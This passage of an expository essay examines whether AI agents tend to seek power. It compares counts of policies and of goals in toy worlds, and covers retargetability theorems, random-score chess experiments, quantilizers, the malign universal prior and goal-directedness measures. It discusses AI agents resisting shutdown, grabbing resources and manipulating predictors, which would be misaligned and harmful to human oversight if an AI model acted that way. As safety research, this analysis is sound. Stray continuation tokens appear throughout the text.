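If the agent had only one step, one third would stop and two thirds would run to the end in every row. The shares diverge as the number of steps grows. With 100 steps, the share of lookup tables that run to the end falls to about 2.5 in a billion billion, the share of reduced policies stays just above one half, and the share of final-state goals is still two thirds. A random lookup table runs to the end only if it avoids the stop command at every step, so its chance of doing so shrinks with each added step.

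The share of tables also depends on what fraction of the commands is fatal. If the agent could go in ten directions instead of two, 39 percent of tables and 90 percent of reduced policies would last all ten steps, and 91 percent of final-state goals would be best achieved by lasting that long (counting each direction as a final state). So power-seeking is not always rare among lookup tables, but it is rare when a policy has many occasions to give up power and a random action has a good chance of doing so.

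It is debatable whether the tenth and last step should count, since an agent that stops then gives up no later choices. If we require a policy to keep running only for the first nine steps, the share rises to 2.6 percent of lookup tables and 75 percent of reduced policies.

### Drawing policies by drawing goals

Each row about goals in the table comes from an induced distribution, the one that results from drawing a goal at random and taking its best policy. If μ is the measure over goals, policy π gets the share

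P(π) = μ{goals for which π is the best policy}.

Several actions can be tied as best for the same goal, so we need a rule for counting them. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal for a goal if at least one of the best policies takes it. In the ten-step example with final-state goals, going left first and going right first are then both optimal for every goal, because either way the agent can still end up in any of the three states. Stopping first is optimal for a third of goals. These shares add up to more than one, so they are not a distribution. Tarsney's rule splits ties evenly, which gives shares of 4/9 for going left, 4/9 for going right and 1/9 for stopping.

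In a deterministic world, a sequence of actions fixes everything the agent will observe, so there is exactly one complete history for each sequence. If the utilities of the histories are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every sequence has the same chance of being best. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the agent's choice depends only on which history ranks highest. Random lookup tables also give each sequence an equal share, which is why they agree with action-observation-history goals.

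The match even covers the entries for situations the agent never reaches, provided we take the policy that would be best from every situation. In any situation, each of the three commands leads to the same number of complete histories, so each is equally likely to lead to the best one still available. Which command is best is independent of how high the best available utility is, so it does not affect which command is best one step earlier. The entries are therefore independent. Drawing a random goal of this kind and solving for its best policy is equivalent to filling in a lookup table by rolling a fair three-sided die, which also explains why Turner found no convergence for such goals.

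Other kinds of goals usually induce unequal shares, and the inequality comes from the layout of the particular world. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) supports this by showing that if rewards are uniformly distributed and the rules by which actions lead to new states are also random, every deterministic policy has the same weight on average. This is because for any world that suits one policy, there is an equally likely world with the actions relabeled that suits another. The result does not extend to two other standard models of behavior, in which agents choose partly at random. The tilt toward running in the ten-step example appears because we fixed a world in which "stop" is permanent and "left" is not.

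Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it is to result from drawing a random reward function and solving for a good policy than from drawing a policy directly. To estimate this ratio, they generated 10,000 small deterministic worlds with ten states and four actions per state. In half of them, they gave random rewards to some transitions and computed the best policy. In the other half, they filled in the policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing the rewards.

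The most informative feature was how often a policy took a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is, followed by how many other states the policy went on to reach. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed took fewer self-loops and reached more states, as the power-seeking theorems would suggest. Every state had at least one self-loop among its four actions, so a randomly chosen policy takes a self-loop in at least 2.5 of the ten states on average. An agent looking for a good state to stay in has reason to take fewer.

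Rewards in these worlds could depend on the agent's action as well as its state, but the best policies still looked different from random ones. This is because each reward belonged to a single transition, and an agent collected it again every time it repeated that transition. Allowing goals to depend on actions is therefore not enough to make them match random lookup tables, which happens only if goals can give every complete history a value unrelated to the others.

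We can apply the same ratio to a class of policies. In the ten-step example, we are 38 times as likely to get a policy that runs to the end when we draw a final-state goal as when we draw a lookup table.

Policies can also be converted back into goals. For any policy, Shah's construction gives a goal for which that policy is strictly best. Weighting all of these goals equally gives equal weight to every lookup table. Every way of counting policies is therefore equivalent to some way of counting goals, so counting policies is still a choice that someone who thinks in terms of goals could describe and dispute.

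### A coin toss breaks the match

The argument that random histories and random tables agree depends on the world being deterministic. A small example, again only for illustration, shows what happens when it is not. An agent chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and action b always leads to a third room. Each room offers two prizes, and the agent takes one. The six prizes have independent utilities, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

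Let X and Y be the utilities of the better prize in each of the two rooms behind a, and let Z be the better one behind b. All three are the larger of two uniform numbers. Such a number has an average of 2/3, its square has an average of 1/2, and the chance that it falls below any given value x is x². Action a is worth (X + Y)/2 to the agent, so it is better than b with probability ((X + Y)/2)². Averaging over X and Y gives

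¼ · (1/2 + 1/2 + 2 · 2/3 · 2/3) = 17/36,

or about 47 percent.

A lookup table has an entry for the first choice and one for each of the three rooms, with two options in each, so there are 16 tables and half of them start with a. A reduced policy needs one further entry if it starts with b and two if it starts with a, because the agent could then end up in either of two rooms. Four reduced policies therefore start with a and two start with b, so the share starting with a is 2/3. Counting goals, lookup tables and reduced policies gives three different shares.

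If a leads to n equally likely rooms, the share of goals that favor a is 4/9 + 1/(18n), so the gap widens as n grows.

| Rooms behind a | Goals favoring a | Lookup tables starting with a | Reduced policies starting with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 50% | 99.8% |

When action a leads to one of ten rooms, the vast majority of reduced policies start with a, because there are 2^10 ways to plan for the rooms, even though the agent will see only one. Action a gives the agent no more control than b does. After either action, it chooses between two prizes, so its empowerment is one bit. POWER is also the same for both actions, because the better prize is worth 2/3 on average. The only measure of power here that favors a is the number of reachable prizes.

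The value of b is the larger of two uniform numbers, which is above its average of 2/3 five times out of nine. With many rooms behind a, the value of a is almost always close to 2/3, so b is better for slightly more than half of goals.

Once chance is involved, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the six utilities are still independent and identically distributed, but so unequal that the best prize is usually worth far more than the other five together. The agent then goes wherever the best prize might be, even at half the odds. Four of the six prizes are behind a, so a is best for close to 2/3 of goals. If instead most prizes are about equally good but the bad ones differ enormously in how bad they are, the agent cares almost only about avoiding the worst room. Two of the three rooms are behind a, so the worst one is there two times in three, and a is best for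 only about 1/3 of goals. These two cases closely resemble Tarsney's hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents. In both, half of the lookup tables and two thirds of the reduced policies start with a.

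## Why a rare kind of policy can be best for most goals

Power-seeking policies can be rare and still be best for most goals. In the ten-step example, only 1.7 percent of lookup tables keep running to the end, but doing so is best for two thirds of final-state goals. The shares can differ this much because most goals depend on results, and many different policies can have the same result.

In a simple example, a robot outside a locked workshop enters a two-digit code on a keypad and then issues one of ten commands, each of which makes a machine inside build a different object. If we describe a policy only by its code and command, there are 100 × 10 = 1,000 policies. Only one code opens the door. The other 99 leave the robot outside, where its commands do nothing, so 990 policies produce no object. Each of the remaining ten produces a different object. Entering the right code is the power-seeking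 choice, because the robot can then reach ten outcomes instead of one.

Suppose the robot's goal is a random ranking of the eleven outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to come first, so one of the ten objects comes first with probability 10/11, or about 91 percent. Opening the door is therefore best for about 91 percent of goals, even though only 1 percent of policies open it.

The share of goals that favor opening the door depends on which outcomes the goals distinguish. If the goal also depends on which wrong code the robot entered, there are 99 ways to fail, and the share drops to 10/109, or about 9 percent. If it depends on the useless commands too, all 1,000 policies have different outcomes and the share is 1 percent, the same as the share of policies that open the door. If the goal depends only on whether the robot builds something, there are two outcomes, and half of goals favor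 opening the door.

### A map from policies to features

The pseudonymous forum author tailcalled sketched the general pattern in a comment on TurnTrout's *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, a post about whether an agent that maximizes utility can also be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. (TurnTrout is Alexander Turner's forum name.) The sketch breaks the evaluation of a policy π into two steps:

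U(π) = r(f(π))

Here f maps the policy to the features that the goal depends on, and r assigns a value to those features. For a state-based goal, f could give the distribution of states the policy visits, and r would come from the rewards of those states. tailcalled suggested that the vast majority of policies lead to nearly the same features, while a small set of power-seeking policies leads to a far wider range of features. For most choices of r, the best policy would then be one of the power-seeking policies.

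tailcalled did not know how to turn this into a theorem. The argument needs f to send many policies to the same features, but almost all linear maps from a space to itself are invertible, which means that they never send two inputs to the same output. tailcalled thought that the real world was different, because most changes to a policy's parameters have chaotic effects that come to nothing systematic.

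A follow-up comment tried to develop this by splitting the parameters into two parts. If one part makes the agent twitch at random, changing the other only alters the pattern of twitching, which barely affects the features. If one part makes the agent an optimizer and the other specifies its goal, changing the goal changes the features a great deal. But tailcalled soon added that the argument didn't work, at least as written. The workshop example doesn't have this problem because it stipulates which policies have the same result. It shows that the two shares can differ, but not that they do in the real world.

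The same thread explains why someone might want utility functions over policies. A history records what happened, but whether people control an AI also depends on what it would have done if they had given it a different instruction. If nobody presses a robot's off switch, its history may not reveal whether it would have resisted. A utility function over policies can account for this because a policy specifies what the AI would do even in situations that never arise.

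However, tailcalled considered such functions "way way too general". Like Shah's construction, they can make any policy the best one. If every policy in the workshop example gets its own random value, opening the door is best under only 1 percent of these functions. Another participant expected instrumental convergence to return for utility functions over policies that produce "smart" or "powerful" behavior from simple rules. The reply was that a tendency toward powerful behavior is nearly the same as instrumental convergence, so this restriction would nearly assume the conclusion.

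### Chess with random scores

Chess programs offer an experimental comparison between acting at random and pursuing random goals. A traditional program looks ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the resulting positions. It then works backward, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers, so the program contained no chess knowledge except the rules.

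A program that looks ahead has an uninteresting advantage over one that picks moves at random, because it can detect upcoming checkmates. To remove this advantage, Beal and Smith had the opponent search to the same depth and detect the same checkmates, but score every unfinished position as zero and break ties at random. Unless its search reached the end of the game, the opponent played much like a randomly drawn policy. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) reprinted the results.

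| Search depth (plies) | Games | Random scores won | Zero scores won | Draws | Result for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both programs in the experiment searched to the same depth in every match, and the advantage of random scores over constant ones grew as that depth increased. Some accounts incorrectly describe the experiment as deeper searchers beating shallower ones.

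Beal and Smith also tried using random numbers to break ties between positions with the same balance of pieces. This helped too, though less consistently. The program scored 82 percent at four plies and 64 percent at five. They attributed such swings to whether the search ended on a program's own move or its opponent's.

They attributed the advantage to mobility. Random scores favor moves that leave the player many continuations, and such moves tend to be good in chess. Random scores also favor moves that leave the opponent few replies. Suppose a program searches two plies and compares a move that allows one reply with a move that allows three. The opponent will choose the lowest-scoring reply, so the second move is worth the lowest of three random numbers. The first move is better unless its single score is the lowest of all four, so the program prefers it with probability 3/4.

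In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this. They assumed that, after any given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. The program is then more likely to choose one first move over another if it gives the program at least as many choices at every later turn, gives the opponent no more, and changes the number of choices on at least one turn. If every position in the game offers the same number of moves, all first moves are equally likely, which is also why the pixel-flipping agent showed no tendency under action-observation-history goals. They also found that searching deeper does not always make good moves more likely. They proved that it does only under further assumptions about the game.

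In *An Answer*, Beal (1994) expected random scores to help in essentially all games that people like to play. In Go, however, both players have nearly the same number of available moves, and that number falls steadily, so he thought, without having run the experiment, that the random scores might need to be combined with a count of captured stones.

The chess results show that search can turn arbitrary scores into a consistent preference for keeping options open. They provide little evidence about what goals a trained system would have. In Levene and Fenner's model, the program gives each position at the end of its search a new random score, even if the same position appears twice, so it has no lasting goal. Training might produce scores that favor particular positions, including ones with few moves. Smith notes that random scoring also led to extremely weak play compared with using even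 very simple chess knowledge.

### Selection rules that can change their target

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalized the role of search to any process that takes a setting θ, such as a list of values for outcomes, and selects an outcome, possibly with some randomness. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and say that θ favors A if it makes the process more likely to select from A than from B, and favors B if the reverse is true. The process is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the settings turns every θ that favors A into one that favors B. As with Turner's exchanges, if n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many variants of any setting favor B as favor A.

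In the workshop, A contains only "no object" and B contains the ten objects. For a maximizer, swapping the value of "no object" with the value of each object in turn produces ten such rearrangements, which again gives 10/11.

The agent doesn't have to be a maximizer. One that always picks the worst outcome also opens the door for 10/11 of goals, because the worst outcome is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, satisficers (which pick at random among all outcomes whose value reaches some threshold), and quantilizers (which pick at random from a top fraction of the options).

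A rule that ignores the goal and picks one of the eleven outcomes at random also opens the door with probability 10/11. It meets the definition trivially, since no setting makes it favor staying outside. A rule that instead picks one of the 1,000 policies at random stays outside 99 percent of the time for every goal, and rearranging the values doesn't change this. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking a random policy to turning a steering wheel at random, and picking a random outcome to driving to a randomly chosen destination. A "stubborn" rule that picks the same option in every setting is not retargetable away from that option either.

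The main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose the player will die unless the first action is "down". If a rule gives each action a value and picks the action with the highest value, most assignments of values lead it to pick one of the other four, and the player dies. If the values are instead given to the screen the player sees at the end, "down" is best for most assignments, because a living player can reach many more screens. Retargetability over actions and retargetability over outcomes can therefore have opposite effects.

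Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether a learning algorithm would train a player to leave the first room if the reward depended on the items it held at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave under any such reward, so changing the items' values cannot retarget it to the rest of the temple. An algorithm that explores better might find both the key in the first room and the sword a few rooms away. If the player it trains stays for the key, they argue, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make the player leave.

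The details of that example are odd because they also let the player finish with both items. If both have positive value, the pair is always worth more than the key alone, so a reward-maximizing player would leave without swapping. The comparison with DQN is still useful, since an algorithm that cannot find a way out of the room cannot respond to rewards outside it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They support this with informal reasoning about the game rather than new training runs, which does not settle whether real training is retargetable in the relevant way.

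When Turner posted *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* on a forum, he described the results as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. As with the earlier theorems, a count of settings does not predict which one people will use. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such results assume almost nothing about designers. He argues that they show at most that designers must use some judgment, and that anyone who thinks the right reward function will be hard to choose must argue for that separately. The objection is good, but a designer who can find the right setting still needs a process that responds to it, and such a process will also respond to a wrong setting.

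### Between the two counts

A satisficer's behavior can depend heavily on whether it selects among outcomes or policies. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer selects among outcomes, so with random values it opens the workshop door 10/11 of the time at any threshold, provided some outcome is good enough. A satisficer could instead pick at random among all *policies* with good enough results. If "no object" is good enough, all 990 policies that lead to it qualify, along with at most ten others, so the robot almost always stays outside. If the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and some outcome is good enough, this satisficer opens the door about 11 percent of the time with a threshold of 0.1, 50 percent with 0.5 and 85 percent with 0.9. The percentage rises because a higher threshold more often rules out "no object", leaving only rare policies.

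Search has a similar effect. Suppose a process tries policies at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one whose result ranks highest under a randomly drawn goal.

| Policies tried | Chance that the chosen policy opens the door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| No limit | 91% |

After ten tries, the process has usually produced only failures, so the goal makes little difference to what it selects. By Turner and Tadepalli's definition, the process becomes retargetable from "no object" to the ten objects at 693 tries, when it is more likely than not to have found any given one of the ten useful policies.

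With a single try, the chance of opening the door equals the share of policies that open it, and with unlimited tries it equals the share of goals that favor opening it. Any number of tries in between gives a chance between these two shares, so neither share alone is enough to predict what a selection process will produce. The prediction also depends on how thoroughly the process searches and how strongly the goal affects which policies it keeps.

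## Counting only capable or simple policies

Most lookup tables do nothing useful, and nobody would build an agent by filling one in at random. A fairer count would include only policies that pass some test of competence. The forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* also makes its claim about this smaller group. In its example, a mind picked for running a paperclip factory does only what the test requires. When it has nothing left to do, it might shut down, sit in an empty loop or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction.

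### What passing a test guarantees

The ten-step example, where at each step an agent can go left, go right or stop for good, makes this claim exact. Suppose a test sets a correct direction for each of the first five steps, and a policy passes only if it gets all five right. One in 3^5 = 243 lookup tables passes, and every passing table keeps the agent going for at least five steps. The test does not constrain the last five entries, so each of them is "stop" in a third of the passing tables. The agent therefore continues to the end in (2/3)^5, or about 13 percent, of the passing tables.

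Among reduced policies, 63 pass. Of these, 31 stop in the last five steps and 32 run to the end. If the test lasts all ten steps, every passing policy runs to the end under either count.

We can also draw final-state goals at random and keep the agents that pass the test. An agent that most wants to end up left or right never stops, so it chooses all five directions correctly one time in 32. An agent that most wants to end up stopped doesn't care when it stops, so it picks among all three commands and passes one time in 243. Agents that want to stop therefore pass far less often.

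| What gets equal weight | Run to the end, out of all | Run to the end, out of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table policies | 1.7% | 13% |
| Reduced policies | 50% | 51% |
| Final-state goals | 67% | 94% |

For lookup tables, the post is right that selection affects only what the test examines. The share rises from 1.7 to 13 percent only because five of the ten chances to stop have already gone by. In the comments, zulupineapple, who wrote the post, agreed that a random program that does a given task is almost certainly more dangerous than a random program from a larger set, but maintained that the dangerous fraction is still small. Whether it stays small depends on how many of the agent's steps the test covers. An eight-step test would raise the share to 44 percent.

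### Do capable programs share a method?

The entries of a random table are independent, but a real program computes its entries with shared code, so its behavior during the test can help predict its behavior afterward. Several readers of the post made similar arguments. One suggested that most competent programs probably plan backward from a desired outcome in some form, because doing so is useful for so many tasks. If a domain is too large for a lookup table, a program that reasons about causes and effects can learn more from its data. Such a program could also infer that acquiring power would let it choose from a much larger set of outcomes.

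Zulupineapple replied that understanding consequences doesn't determine what a program does about them. A paperclip maker might understand that destroying the Earth would yield paperclips and still not do it. Zulupineapple didn't know whether 1 percent or 99 percent of random programs would explicitly predict the future, but said few would have the motives that instrumental convergence requires. A chess program whose planner considers only chess moves can plan to win and still never resist being switched off. Another reader answered that such a program would show instrumental convergence within chess, by carrying out subplans that help with many other plans.

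They also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. A critic of the post pointed out that AlphaZero's designers did not search at random among Go programs. Zulupineapple was willing to call it a random program from the set that plays Go well. If a random change during training had made AlphaZero try to get more computing power, the change would not have helped it win simulated games, so training would probably have discarded it. This argument is sound for a drive that has some drawback and no benefit during training, but it is weaker for a general method, such as planning, that helps on the training tasks and also applies outside them.

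The earlier objection that "random program" means nothing without a distribution applies here too. By "random", zulupineapple meant nearly anything that isn't entirely intentional, and compared machine learning to picking a random point on a map and then moving to the nearest point 2 km above sea level. This gives a different distribution from drawing evenly among all points at that height. Zulupineapple expected the two to be close, but they might not be. If a lone mountain stood in a wide plain, every starting point on the plain would lead to it, even if it had only a small share of the points at that height.

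### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a type of agent that connects counting policies with optimizing a goal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by γ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). When q = 1 it draws from γ, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

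Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from only a tenth of γ, so each action is at most 10 times as likely as under γ. If costs are never negative, the expected cost can grow by at most the same factor.

In the workshop example, 10 of the 1,000 policies open the door, and each leads to a different object. If γ weights all 1,000 policies equally and the goal is a random ranking of the ten objects and "no object", then on average five objects rank above "no object". The top 1 percent consists of ten policies, so on average half of them open the door.

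| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of opening the door | Taylor's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | No limit |

The first row gives the share of policies that open the door, and the last row gives the share of goals that favor opening it. Lowering q from 1 to 0.001 moves the result from the first share to the second.

Drawing at random from the policies that pass a test is also quantilizing, with the pass rate as q. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly describes sampling from a generative model conditioned on the right thing as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The five-step test, for example, turns a random draw of lookup tables into a 1/243-quantilizer. Taylor's limit allows this quantilizer to run to the end up to 243 times as often as an untested table. Untested tables run to the end 1.7 percent of the time, so the limit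 is above 100 percent and rules nothing out. The actual factor is 7.6, because the test doesn't cover the last five steps.

The guarantee is only as good as γ. If γ is modeled on people who know the door code, opening the door is an ordinary action, and a quantilizer will often do it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if such plans are very unlikely under γ, which assumes that someone has found such a γ. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Repetition weakens the guarantee too. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each of ten steps can follow a particular course of action up to 10^10 times as often as an agent that samples its actions from γ.

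A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought another of Taylor's theorems was more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which modern chatbot training already applies by penalizing moves too far from a base policy. Under that theorem, if all anyone knows about the true costs is that a base policy keeps them low on average, no method earns more reward than quantilizing under the same limit on the worst-case expected cost.

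Choosing a γ that favors short programs creates another problem. One critic argued that a 2^−n-quantilizer over such a γ does about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to strategies describable in n bits, up to a constant number of extra bits. The best n-bit strategy has a weight of roughly 2^−n in γ, so the quantilizer's top 2^−n fraction must be about that good. If a short program could score well by seizing control of resources, its shortness alone would give it substantial weight in γ.

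### Short programs and short goals

Weighting policies by simplicity departs from a uniform count much further than most tests do. Writing out a lookup table for the ten-step example takes about 46,800 bits, and fewer than one table in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than that. Almost all the tables in a uniform count therefore have no pattern. *Goals and short descriptions* contrasts such tables with policies produced by reinforcement learning from a simple reward, which have much shorter descriptions. But a short description doesn't make a policy goal-directed, since the policy that always takes the same action has an even shorter one.

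Suppose the correct direction in the five-step test is left every time. The program "always go left" passes and runs to the end. The program "go left five times, then stop" also passes, but it has to keep count. If counting and stopping take 8 extra bits and each bit halves a program's weight, the second program has 1/256 the weight of the first, so a preference for short programs favors continuing. However, a programming language could make the agent stop when its program runs out of instructions. In that language, a plain list of five lefts would stop right after the test and might be the shortest program that passes. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, but in small examples that constant can change the result.

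Weighting goals by simplicity gives another measure. If the world has a short description and running time doesn't matter, every short utility function has a best policy with a short program, because the program can find the policy by exhaustive search. But a policy with a short program may fit only a very complicated utility function, as Ngo's partly random agent does.

Suppose an agent moves left with 95 percent probability at each step and right otherwise, in a world with no stop command. Its program needs only a line of code and a call to a random number generator. A utility function that makes its exact sequence of moves strictly best has to contain a record of when it went right, since anyone could recover the sequence by searching for the function's maximum. That record takes about 286 bits per thousand steps and grows for as long as the agent runs.

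Ngo expected people to respond that the agent maximizes a simple function but makes random errors at a fixed rate. Another participant observed that if the randomness comes from outside the agent, the utility function can refer to that source and stay short. Both responses work for this agent, but they describe the agent by the process that produces its behavior, which is close to counting programs.

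The example doesn't show that simple programs avoid power. Suppose an agent in the ten-step world keeps going, except that at each step it has a one in ten chance of picking one of the three commands at random. Its chance of stopping at each step is 1/30, so it lasts all ten steps 71 percent of the time. If this agent ran for long, a simplicity measure over utility functions that must fit every move would give it very little weight, even though it usually keeps its power.

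Turner replied to Ngo that reward functions have a structure that utility functions over whole histories can lack. Reward adds up over time, so there are usually ways to earn it repeatedly, and an agent has to stay safe to keep using them. Turner agreed that sampling utility functions over histories uniformly might not lead to instrumental convergence. But he conjectured that if simpler functions got more weight, the ones that lead to power-seeking "might have most of the measure". In another discussion, he mentioned a "somewhat weak" result of this kind for state-based rewards.

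When discussing the pixel-flipping agent, however, Turner gave a reason to doubt the conjecture for goals that can refer to actions. A function that gives 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular step after a particular history, and 0 otherwise, is fairly short, and there is one for every action, including the fatal one. He expected a preference for simplicity to change the exact shares for such goals but not to create any interesting tendency. Shah's general argument about simplicity would have given a reason to expect one, but he withdrew it. Without that argument, how strongly simple goals favor power-seeking depends on which goals are simple in the chosen language.

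### Agents inside short programs

Zulupineapple had listed one possible weakness in the original post, which was that simple utility maximizers might be rare among minds in general but still be the smallest minds that can pass a test. A reader took an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to show that a random search over programs returns mostly consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions for their results.

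Christiano's argument is about the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the prior includes all programs that output strings and gives shorter ones more weight. To predict the next part of a sequence, it discards every program that disagrees with the data so far and averages over the rest. It therefore tests programs and then does a weighted count of those that pass, like zulupineapple's proposal to keep only the programs that classify some cat pictures correctly.

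Short programs can describe the physics of entire universes, some of which might contain intelligent life. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a civilization that discovers that its physics is a very simple program and infers that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. It works out which sequences those people are trying to predict and arranges for its universe to output them, perhaps by controlling extremely high-energy events or arranging matter in clumps the size of stars. Because its predictions are accurate, its program is not ruled out, and it can then change a later prediction to get something it wants. Even if the civilization made this attempt with a probability of only 1 percent, that would add only about 7 bits to the description of its program's output.

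The honest competing program simulates our universe and reads off the data from one particular camera. Christiano argues that picking out an arbitrary camera takes more bits than picking out a signal that a civilization has deliberately made easy to find.

A critic objected that the civilization can't know how its universe's program produces output. If the program has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, there are 3^80 combinations, and nothing inside the universe indicates which is right, so intelligence doesn't help. Christiano replied that the civilization can control many possible output channels at once and ignore those it can't affect, so it doesn't have to guess a single rule. That answers the objection only if the channels it can control have more total weight than the ones that read off cameras, which Christiano thinks is overwhelmingly likely but has not calculated.

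*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings that live inside a program can't work out what it predicts. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) takes the argument more seriously than Wyeth had before but keeps many reservations. A reader commenting on that post suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs, which makes the method computable and preserves versions of its main guarantees.

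Even if Christiano is right, the result is narrower than the reader of zulupineapple's post made it sound. The short programs in the argument are laws of physics, and the consequentialists live in the universes those laws produce. The argument also ignores limits on computation, and simulating a universe to classify cat pictures would take an absurd amount of it. But it shows how the reasoning about lookup tables can fail. How a random table behaves on a test is unrelated to how it behaves afterward, but a program that passes because something inside it wanted to pass may behave very differently once the test is over.

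### Measuring goal-directedness against a baseline

Several researchers have tried to define how goal-directed a policy is without letting every policy qualify through a made-up utility function. Vanessa Kosoy's definition charges for the description of the goal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

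C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g.

Here C measures complexity in bits, with penalties for computing time and memory, and D is a penalty for unusual beliefs. A high g means that a policy must be much more complex than the goal to do this well. In chess, for example, the rules and the aim of winning fit on a page, but a program that plays well at a reasonable speed is far more complex. Shah's construction scores close to zero because its utility function is as complex as the policy it describes.

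For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g roughly measures how rare it is for a policy to do as well as the one being scored, when each policy has weight 2^−C. The definition therefore contains a simplicity measure over policies. Kosoy conjectured that the average g of randomly drawn policies can't be much more than the complexity of the process that draws them, so high intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance. If the conjecture is true, goal-directed policies are rare under any simple distribution over policies, but a complex selection process could still produce them regularly.

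MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a uniformly random policy as their baseline. They ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal, with some level of competence β, than by assuming that it picks actions at random:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions))]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π_β is the most random policy at a given level of competence. The sum is over the agent's decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Using natural logarithms, the mouse scores 0.19 if it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time and log 2, or 0.69, if it always does.

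In the ten-step example, if the goal is simply to be running at the end, an agent that always achieves it scores 10 · log(3/2) = 4.05 on this measure. This is minus the logarithm of 1.7 percent, the share of lookup tables that run to the end. An agent that always ends up stopped scores only 0.02 for the goal of being stopped, because 98.3 percent of tables do the same. Running to the end is much stronger evidence of a goal because random behavior rarely leads to it.

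MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell because more policies did well. But when they searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest target squares and a goal of reaching only those squares fitted it well.

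They avoid Shah's problem by leaving the agent's own actions out of the goal. If a goal can depend on those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be uninformative. A low score can also mean that the researcher has looked at the wrong variables. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the world.

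Later work uses other baselines. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model 0 if it performs a task no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore be fully goal-directed and still fail to build the tallest tower. However, this score requires an independent estimate of the model's abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioral experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent is an optimal maximizer and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Language models probably don't meet these assumptions, so the paper also examines the model's internal representations for information related to the goal.

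## How the description of the world changes the count

Every share calculated so far depends on which items the person describing the world counts as distinct, such as three final states or 59,049 command sequences. The same robot in the same building can have three possible outcomes or thousands, depending on the description, and the share of goals or policies that favor power changes accordingly.

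### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example of this difficulty. He considered a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the rim. He asked for the chance that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the rim) is longer than a side of the triangle. Three reasonable ways of choosing the chord at random give three different answers.

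- Pick two points on the rim at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lands between the other two corners, which happens 1/3 of the time.
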